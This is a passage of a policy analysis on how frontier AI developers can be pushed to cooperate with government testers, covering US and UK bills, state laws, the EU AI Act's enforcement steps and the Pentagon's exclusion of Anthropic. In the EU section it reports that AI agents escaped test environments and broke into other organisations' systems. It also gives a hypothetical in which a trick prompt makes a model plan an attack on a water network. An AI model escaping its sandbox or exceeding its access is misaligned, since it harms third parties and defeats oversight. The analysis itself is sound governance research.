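| European paper and PVC | Two industries, through their associations | Mostly the industries' own figures | Moderate | Faded once the schemes began | None over the schemes |
| US nuclear power | About 55 utilities | Plant operations, to INPO and the NRC | Strong | Continuous | Yes |
| Frontier AI in the United States and Britain | Five main American developers | Signed agreements, but rarely the depth of access | Uncertain | Uncertain | None over releases, though some agencies hold other powers |

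Frontier AI's greatest advantage in sustaining voluntary cooperation is its small number of firms. Ellison and Wolfram note that it took more than 20 drug companies to make up three-quarters of the market, so no single company could expect to prevent regulation by restraining itself. AI has only five main developers, so each has more influence over whether a law passes and can more easily notice when another stops cooperating. This advantage shrinks if newcomers and publishers of open weights catch up, since few of them have signed any agreement.

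AI testing does badly on visibility because politicians can't look up how much access a developer gave its testers. In the other industries, the clearest changes were in card rates and list prices, which politicians could look up. The drug companies' private discounts and the Responsible Care codes are therefore better guides than public list prices to what a threat might achieve in AI testing.

The strength of the threat to AI developers is harder to judge. The Senate passed its cap on card rates by a large majority, but the Hawley-Blumenthal bill was still in committee in June 2026, and AI developers have seen nothing as definite as a 14 per cent cap or a tax with a starting date. It is equally doubtful that the threat will last. Political interest in AI rises and falls between releases, while a nuclear utility knows that the NRC will oversee it for as long as its reactor runs.

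An existing regulator may matter more than any of the other conditions, because it can provide a lasting threat and see conduct that the public can't. In the nuclear and Clean Air Act cases, a regulator could inspect a particular firm and punish it without waiting for a new law. But seven cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, especially when a strong regulator and a lasting threat so often occur together. The number of members, for example, may also help explain why INPO achieved more than Responsible Care, which was a larger group.

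Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw more hopeful lessons from nuclear power and aviation in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They argue that groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, can use their members' expertise to reduce new risks without overburdening firms. They may be right about sharing expertise. But the FAA can ground an aircraft and the NRC can close a reactor, so the voluntary programmes in those industries worked alongside a regulator's power to stop operations, which AI testing in the United States and Britain lacks.

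The nuclear comparison has other weaknesses. When INPO began, most American utilities were regional monopolies whose prices the states regulated, so a utility that shut a reactor for repairs didn't lose customers to a rival. An AI developer that postpones a model may lose customers within weeks. Nuclear engineers also knew fairly well what a safely run plant looked like, while AI testers are still working out how to measure many of the dangers they look for.

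The price studies are a poor guide for a different reason. A card issuer could satisfy Congress by lowering its rate, and everyone agreed on what a lower rate was. Legislators have no equally simple number for judging whether a developer has cooperated with its testers. The chemical industry is a closer comparison, since its members shared a damaged reputation and promised to follow good practices that outsiders couldn't easily check. But even there, the government collected emissions figures from both members and non-members.

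Without that legal duty to report, King and Lenox could not have discovered that Responsible Care's members were doing no better than anyone else. They say a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. To repeat it for AI testing, a researcher would need a record of what each developer gave the testers for every model.

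## How credible the threat of AI legislation is in the United States and Britain

In June 2026, with the Hawley-Blumenthal bill stuck in committee, a developer could reasonably have ignored the threat of a federal testing law. By December, members of Congress had made several more proposals and Democrats had won both chambers. How seriously developers should take the threat now depends on whether anyone has drafted a law, whether a majority would pass it and whether the president or prime minister would accept it. It also depends on whether legislators face a deadline and whether developers could avert the law by cooperating.

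### The federal bills

The toughest proposal with a full text is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026. As MeriTalk describes it, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. They would also have to share information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In general, the developer could release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

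This amounts to a veto with a large loophole, because the developer may go ahead if the government misses its deadline. An overworked NSA could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. A developer might also gain by answering questions slowly, unless the clock stops while the agency waits for answers.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI bill on 4 June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

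The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced with Trahan's support on 23 July, relies mainly on independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. A developer could therefore still release a model that did badly in a test if the danger was serious but not imminent.

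On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act that includes civil penalties and a similar emergency power, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell's six-point framework of 7 October would have NIST set standards and would require "continuous" testing of models by government and third parties. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide said enforcement was still to be settled and might include civil or criminal penalties.

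| Proposal | Testing or checking | Power to stop a model | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory NSA review of up to 60 days | Release generally depends on carrying out recommendations | Bill in two House committees |
| FRONTIER Act | Mainly independent audits | Emergency orders | House bill, which Trahan is rewriting |
| SAFE AI Act | Outside checks on developers' work | Emergency orders | Outline |
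| Cantwell's framework | Continuous testing by government and third parties | Undecided | Principles |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Compulsory programme in the Department of Energy | A ban on release for developers that don't take part | Senate bill, still in committee in June |

Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced theirs with less than eight weeks left, so they were probably setting out a position for the next Congress.

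### A new majority and an unwilling president

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that from January Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. This will first affect the committees, whose chairs largely decide which bills get a hearing. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Her position has hardened since earlier in 2026, when she co-sponsored a bill that provided only for voluntary testing standards. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Intelligence Committee, wants NIST to lead a process for testing and verifying models.

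Passing a law is harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The Democrats would need the votes of up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

The Senate has reached majorities of that size on AI. In July 2025 it voted 99 to 1 to strip a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and on 9 November 2026 it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill dealing partly with data centres' energy costs. But neither vote was about testing models. In one exit poll from the election, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but the question combined the two subjects. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, so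 many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills.

On the day of the accord, President Trump said "there should be tremendous self-regulation", Gold and Talcott (2026) reported in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*. In March his administration had asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and his June executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing. He might sign a law based on disclosure, especially if it overrode state laws, but he seems unlikely to sign one that lets the NSA hold up a release.

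A veto would delay the threat without removing it. The next president takes office in January 2029. A company that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year would give a law enacted that month about 82 per cent of the weight of one enacted in December 2026, about 25 months earlier. However, a company that releases models every few months may not plan that far ahead.

Competition with China gives opponents of compulsory review a strong argument, because 60 days is a long time to hold back an American model while Chinese companies release theirs. Sponsors have taken this seriously. Trahan promised rules that would not smother American innovation, and a new House caucus on AI safety says it wants to curb the dangers without giving up the American lead. The argument is strongest against a power to delay releases and weaker against a duty to publish a safety plan, which takes a developer very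 little time. Measures aimed at China also compete with AI safety rules for space in the bills that do pass. In November the House leaders of both parties backed adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill, one of the few large bills Congress passes every year.

Democrats also disagree about who should be in charge of AI legislation. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Gottheimer's bill already has to get through two committees. Héritier and Lehmkuhl expected this sort of division to weaken a government's control.

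The industry has lobbied hardest for a single national rule. In support, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on the CCIA's own assumptions about how fast businesses will adopt AI.

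Supporters of AI laws have organised as well. In June the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. On 19 November she announced that her bill would let stronger state laws stand. The advertisements may not have changed her mind, since she had also heard from many other critics. But in the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, firms can head off a law with small concessions only while its supporters find it too expensive to organise, and that obstacle seems smaller for supporters of AI laws than it was.

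### Whether cooperation would prevent a law

The weakest part of the threat is its link to how developers treat government testers. Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing can't substitute for compulsory review, and Jacobs wants a law so that safety "never depends on a company's promise". If they mean this, they will still want a law even when a developer gives CAISI everything it asks for. For these legislators, *p* and *q* in the earlier calculation are nearly the same.

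Cooperation could matter more to Republicans whose votes the sponsors need, and to a president who has to justify a veto. Suppose Congress has a 60 per cent chance of passing a testing law and the president has a 25 per cent chance of signing it. Ignoring overrides, the law then has a 15 per cent chance of being enacted. If the developers' cooperation lets the president argue that the voluntary system works, the chance that he signs might fall to 15 per cent, and the chance of enactment to 9 per cent. Using the earlier figures of $2 billion for the law's cost and 0.8 for the discount factor, that six-point drop is worth $96 million to a developer.

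These probabilities are guesses, but they show whom the developers have to impress. A president who wants to justify vetoing a bill, or a lobbyist who wants to argue against it, needs only signed agreements and a count of completed tests. A sponsor who wanted testers to have better access could offer to drop or soften a bill if they reported getting it, but the sponsors argue publicly that voluntary access isn't enough.

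### State laws and the attempt to override them

The states are a second source of threat, and they have already passed laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach in which companies are trusted to design their own precautions but must disclose evidence that public bodies have the means to check. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar model.

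Neither California's law nor New York's requires developers to give government testers access to their models. The version that New York's legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that rule was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. So far the states threaten developers only with disclosure duties and fines for breaching them.

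States could go further, and more easily than Congress, because their bills don't need votes in the US Senate or the president's signature. After November's elections, Democrats will hold 30 governorships and full control of six more state governments than before. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers.

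The Trump administration has tried to stop state AI laws without an act of Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws. In reply, the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

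Federal pressure on states can work even if the legal theory behind it is weak. In February the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill on safety plans and incident reporting, and called it "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department, although it had already postponed the original law once. In both states, the federal government cast its own shadow of hierarchy over legislatures that might otherwise have regulated developers.

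The pressure has not ended the effort to pass the bill, even in Utah. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5 and plans to introduce the bill again.

Congress, unlike the president, can pass a federal law that displaces state laws, which lawyers call preemption. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. It would have replaced the California, New York and Illinois laws with federal standards that state attorneys general could still enforce. Developers would have kept similar duties, but no state could have added to them. A developer releasing four models a year would have released 12 before the states could act again.

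The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, bars states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of what the existing state laws do. Trahan's revision of 19 November would make the federal rules a minimum, so that any more protective state law would survive. By the end of November Obernolte had not accepted the change, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

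Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer expects state laws to cost it $500 million and a federal law to cost it $300 million. If the federal law replaces all the state laws, the developer saves $200 million and has good reason to support the bill. If the federal law only sets minimum requirements and leaves the state laws in force, and complying with it covers $100 million of their cost, the developer pays $300 million plus the remaining $400 million. That is $200 million more than under the state laws alone, so it will probably oppose the bill.

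The industry would therefore support a federal ceiling but not a floor, because only a ceiling would stop states from setting stricter rules. That would also remove the threat of state legislation, and government testers would gain nothing if the ceiling came only with another disclosure law. Congress could ask for more, for example by exempting from state rules only developers that give federal testers full access. This would reward each developer for its own conduct, as a lighter law for cooperative firms would.

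### Developers that ask for a law

Some developers now want Congress to legislate. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that it would override some state laws and let the government halt a model only through a federal judge. A senator could not pressure Anthropic into granting access by threatening to pass such a law, because the company wants it passed.

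The company may still fear what Congress would do to the draft. Suppose the developer in the example expects to pay $500 million under state laws if Congress does nothing. A mild federal law that replaces those laws would cost it $300 million, and a strict one with an NSA review would cost it $1 billion. Compared with no federal law, the mild version would save it $200 million and the strict version would add $500 million. It should want Congress to start legislating only if it thinks the chance of the strict version is below about 29 per cent.

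A developer that wants a mild law, unlike one that fears any law, can accept test results that show a need for rules, as long as they don't also show a need for a power to block releases. It would benefit from a record of weaknesses that testers found and its engineers fixed before release, because such a record would suggest that testing works without that power. It would be much less willing to have testers report a problem that nobody could fix before the launch.

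Developers' public support for regulation is weak evidence of how credible the threat of legislation is, because they may expect a law and want to shape it, or they may want protection from 50 state legislatures. Requests for a national standard from a trade group such as the CCIA fit the second explanation better. A developer's position on a specific clause, such as a 60-day review, is more informative than its support for regulation in general.

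### The White House accord and its deadlines

The administration's alternative to a law is the accord of 29 September, in which six companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign the accord.

The accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits, as PYMNTS notes. Duball took the accord as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, without saying what they would be, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether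 to turn the accord into laws or regulations.

On 3 December the companies accepted deadlines of 31 December for hiring an auditor and 31 January for minimum internal standards. They also made smaller promises to form an internal team by the end of the year and announce by then how they will introduce controls that keep models out of systems they shouldn't enter. According to the White House statement carried by CNA, they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January. Semafor, quoted by Political Wire, wrote that the meeting added "heft" to the agreement but still called it nonbinding.

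The announced terms attach no consequence to a missed deadline. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might be breaking the law, but one that hired its auditor after the deadline probably would not be. Outsiders could easily notice that a company had no auditor but would find it harder to judge the quality of its internal standards.

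The timing still gives the deadlines some force. The White House task force on AI adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle the technology (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends around 12 February, less than two weeks after the second deadline. A company that had missed both deadlines would give the task force, and a Democratic Congress looking for witnesses, a simple example of self-regulation failing. The companies therefore have a reason to meet the deadlines, but a company could keep all its promises and still refuse testing by CAISI.

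### Britain's missing bill

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It won a large majority. In the King's Speech later that month, which set out its legislative plans, the new government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation, but the accompanying list of bills did not include an AI bill. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the government's testing institute more independence from ministers.

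The Guardian attributed the delay of February 2025 partly to a wish to align with the Trump administration. In June the newspaper reported that Kyle now planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright. That bill was at least a year away, and the bitter copyright dispute between AI companies and the creative industries was likely to slow it. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier models. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive bill.

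The obstacles to AI legislation in Britain differ from those in the United States. The British government faces no presidential veto and could use its majority to pass a testing law within months. But it has published no draft and set no date, and after more than two years of postponement, developers have little reason to expect either soon. Ministers could revive the threat quickly after a scandal or another release like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they would have to consider the reaction in Washington, since almost all the companies affected are American.

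Another weakness of Kyle's version of the bill as a threat was that it would mainly have compelled companies to do what they had already agreed to do. Suppose full access costs a developer $20 million for each model. A developer that refuses saves $20 million a model until the law passes, then pays the same as one that cooperated from the start, so refusing is cheaper however likely the law is. Such a law could be well worth having for the access it compels, but the prospect of it gives developers no financial reason to cooperate early unless it also threatens them with something worse than the access itself, such as heavy fines for earlier refusals or a veto over releases.

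## The European Union's written sequence of enforcement steps

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already impose the kind of penalties Kyle's bill seemed to lack, including heavy fines for refusing access to a model.

The Act applies to providers, meaning companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, including American companies. Its strictest duties cover models "with systemic risk". ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* gives the threshold as 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training, a tenth of the figure in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

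### From dialogue to recall

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers, begins with technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and a provider discuss how the provider handles risks. The Commission calls these talks a "first tool of choice" and says the office may use its formal powers if the talks are not sufficient. Independent experts drafted a code of practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The dialogues and the code form the base of an enforcement pyramid.

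The table lists the steps from mildest to harshest, following Article 91, Article 92, Article 93 and Article 101 of the Act.

| Step | Who decides | Trigger | Risk for a provider that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | AI Office | Any question about compliance | A formal request |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Commission, sometimes at the request of its scientific panel | A need to check compliance | A fine, which also applies to incomplete or misleading answers |
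| Evaluation with compelled access (Article 92) | AI Office, after consulting a board of member states | Too little information to judge compliance, or a possible systemic risk | A fine |
| Mitigation measures (Article 93) | Commission | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | A fine |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Commission | The Commission finds it "necessary and appropriate" | A fine |

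Article 101 caps the fine at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear the provider's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, explains what access means. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs of what the testers do. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially hinder the evaluation, so a provider that offers only the public version would probably risk the same fine as one that refuses access. These rules do more to secure meaningful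 access than the voluntary agreements or a simple fine for refusing entry.

Suppose a provider had a turnover of €20 billion last year and full access would cost it €100 million. The largest possible fine is 3 per cent of that turnover, or €600 million, so refusing saves money only if the chance of that fine is below one in six. Because the cap depends on the previous year's turnover, it is a smaller share of a fast-growing company's current turnover. If sales have tripled since then, the cap is 1 per cent of this year's turnover.

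The harshest step is weakly worded, because Article 93 only lets the Commission "request" a withdrawal. The penalty in Article 101 for ignoring the request is another fine. If the model earns the same provider €2 billion a year in Europe, paying €600 million and continuing to sell is cheaper than obeying, unless the Commission can fine it repeatedly. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally mount up while a refusal lasts, but does not clearly authorise them. The provider might obey anyway, because many business customers would drop a model the Commission wanted off the market.

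The July regulation also allows the Commission to order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. This is the closest the EU comes to a veto before release, but it requires a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, so a bad test result alone isn't enough. The Commission could probably make that finding against a provider that did nothing about a known danger, but it might not be able to if the provider had followed the code carefully and still produced a dangerous model. The Commission issued the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which let it set the details of evaluations and of proceedings for fines. Neither article mentions interim measures, so a provider could argue in court that the Act doesn't give the Commission this power.

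### What the Commission has used since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's earlier supervision as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, discussed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("The EU asks AI developers to detail their safety practices"). The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies.

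Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that all the companies that received the safety questions had answered by November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* ("Brussels wants more explanations from OpenAI and Anthropic"). She had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about AI agents that had escaped from test environments over the summer and broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. The companies had filed incident reports, but she said the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reported. A regulator can therefore remain poorly informed even when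 companies answer every letter. Virkkunen also suspected that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* ("Europe will investigate OpenAI and Anthropic"). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" so far. The Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine.

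The Commission is still preparing to evaluate models itself. In September it was building secure test environments and discussing them with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In November it hired a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini to develop tests of hacking ability and carry out assessments on demand. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations". Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside developers' offices, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026).

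### Models that are not yet on the market

Lawyers disagree about how far the EU's powers extend to unreleased models. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, think the rules don't cover research, testing or development. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

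A break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, prompted much of this argument. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the research institute LawAI, explains that the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale during the incident. LawAI thinks that Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident within the Act, and that the internal model alone could not have done so.

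The Commission can answer that the Act also requires providers to assess risks that arise while they develop a model. Bloomberg's sources said it might treat the escapes as a failure to assess such risks. If the courts take the narrower view, a developer could deny the AI Office access to a model until the day it goes on sale, even though problems are usually easiest to fix before then.

### How the steps compare with the pyramid

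The Commission has the intermediate measures that Ayres and Braithwaite's broadcasting authority lacked. It can answer a late or evasive reply with another request and then a modest fine. Euractiv describes the Commission sending a second request before it fines a provider for silence. Article 101 doesn't require that second request, so the Commission appears to be more lenient than the law requires. One institution also controls every level, and a provider can read in advance what may happen next. Neither is true of the measures that back CAISI.

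The Act also lets the Commission de-escalate. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and declare the matter closed. If the provider breaks the promise, the July regulation lets the Commission reopen proceedings. Ayres and Braithwaite likewise recommended that regulators forgive firms but remember their past conduct.

They also wanted outsiders to watch the regulator. Companies that build products on a provider's model can complain through a channel the Commission opened on 31 July, and the Commission must let them comment before it closes a case they started. But they don't get the case file, and they may be reluctant to report a provider whose model they depend on.

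Signatories of the code seem to get gentler treatment. The Commission has told them to expect "increased trust", according to LawAI, and plans to focus on checking that they follow the code. It must also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. In August, Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers had received no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

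This matches the theory only if the Commission rewards providers for their conduct rather than for signing the code. OpenAI signed the code and reported the Hugging Face break-in, but LawAI says the company did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public registry of software packages. OpenAI may have had a legal reason, since the Act defines a serious incident by harms such as death or damage to property, and only non-binding guidance extends the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches. LawAI suggests treating companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, a weaker version of the protection pilots get. The Commission could offer this because, unlike UK AISI and CAISI, it can impose fines.

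Any sanction also depends on proving a breach. Martino Lena points out that providers' criteria still partly determine what counts as safe, and she proposes a public classification of the choices providers make, such as when to stop testing. Without common standards, a provider could give testers everything they asked for and still dispute what the results meant.

### Trade pressure and staffing

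A large fine under the AI Act is believable because the Commission has shown it will fine American technology companies. In July it imposed penalties totalling €890 million on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. In September, etailment reported that Google had changed how it displays search results.

Withdrawing a leading American model would hurt the European businesses that rely on it as well as its provider, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. An EU official told AFP, in the article that The New Indian Express carried, that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against these companies because Europe depends on their technology. Providers can see that the EU might hesitate, which weakens the threat of enforcement most at the top of the pyramid. They still answer ordinary requests for information.

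The AI Office employs around 125 people, not all of them in enforcement. Benifei considers this far too few, and the office's use of outside contractors suggests that it needs help with technical work. A small staff can send dozens of letters, but a full evaluation of even one model takes specialists and time. If providers think the office can manage only one or two evaluations a year, most can expect not to be evaluated, however large the fine for refusing.

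### The same finding in Brussels, London and Washington

Suppose testers find, a week before a model's release, that a simple trick prompt makes the model plan a working attack on a water company's network. The table shows what each body could do if the developer did nothing.

| Response | European Commission | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the model more deeply | Can demand access and fine a refusal | Needs the developer's consent | Needs the developer's consent |
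| Have the weakness repaired | Can request mitigation after its own evaluation and fine a refusal | Can only advise | Can only advise |
| Delay the release | Possible through interim measures if the developer also seems to have broken the Act | No power | No power |
| Remove the model after release | Can request withdrawal or recall in the EU | No power | No power |
| Turn to someone else | Can share some information with American authorities | Can alert ministers, who would need a new law to stop the release | Can alert other agencies, including the export control officials in its own department |

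The Commission could not rely on a British or American test alone when asking for mitigation, because Article 93 ties that request to an evaluation under Article 92. Its ordinary procedure would also take far longer than a week. A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and in early December the Commission was still assessing replies about incidents from the summer. OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the flaw that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Informal advice may be the quickest remedy in any jurisdiction when the developer is willing to act. The EU's powers would matter most if a developer refused to fix a flaw.

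The EU also has not had the earliest access. UK AISI received Anthropic's Mythos in April, though it had no power to demand access. The EU's own powers began only in August, and it waited months to test the model after American export control orders. An EU official told AFP that this could happen again.

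## Exclusion from government purchasing as a sanction

A government that has no power to fine a developer or delay its model can still refuse to buy from it. American departments can do this under existing laws, and in March 2026 the Pentagon did it to Anthropic.

A buyer can put pressure on a supplier by declining to renew a contract if the supplier rejects its terms. It can also set eligibility rules. Anthropic, for example, went through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects, and its model Claude needed clearance under FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. Exclusion is harsher because it can also reduce the supplier's sales to other customers. If a department bars a product from its contractors' work, the developer loses those sales too, and a contractor that doesn't want to run two sets of software may drop the product altogether.

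Departments are largely free to choose another vendor, but they need legal authority to ban one. The table compares three powers, using the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) explains the 60-day limit for bringing a case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

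| Power | Main finding | Notice to the supplier beforehand | Where to challenge it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debarment | Usually serious misconduct or failure to perform a contract | Required | Federal district court | All federal agencies, and subcontracts above $45,000 except for off-the-shelf products |
| Section 3252, a 2010 law | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and milder measures aren't reasonably available | Not in the statute, but the Constitution may require it | Federal district court | The Pentagon's national security systems |
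| Section 4713, a 2018 law | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate the technology, and milder measures aren't reasonably available | Required | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice | A department's contracts and subcontracts |

### How the Pentagon came to exclude Anthropic

The two sides agreed on most of the facts in Judge Rita Lin's California order. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could neither see how the military used Claude nor block a prohibited use.

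In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that the law hadn't caught up with AI's surveillance capabilities. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a supplier limiting lawful military operations. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

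On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later noted that the two threats contradicted each other, since using the Act would have meant that the company was essential to national security.

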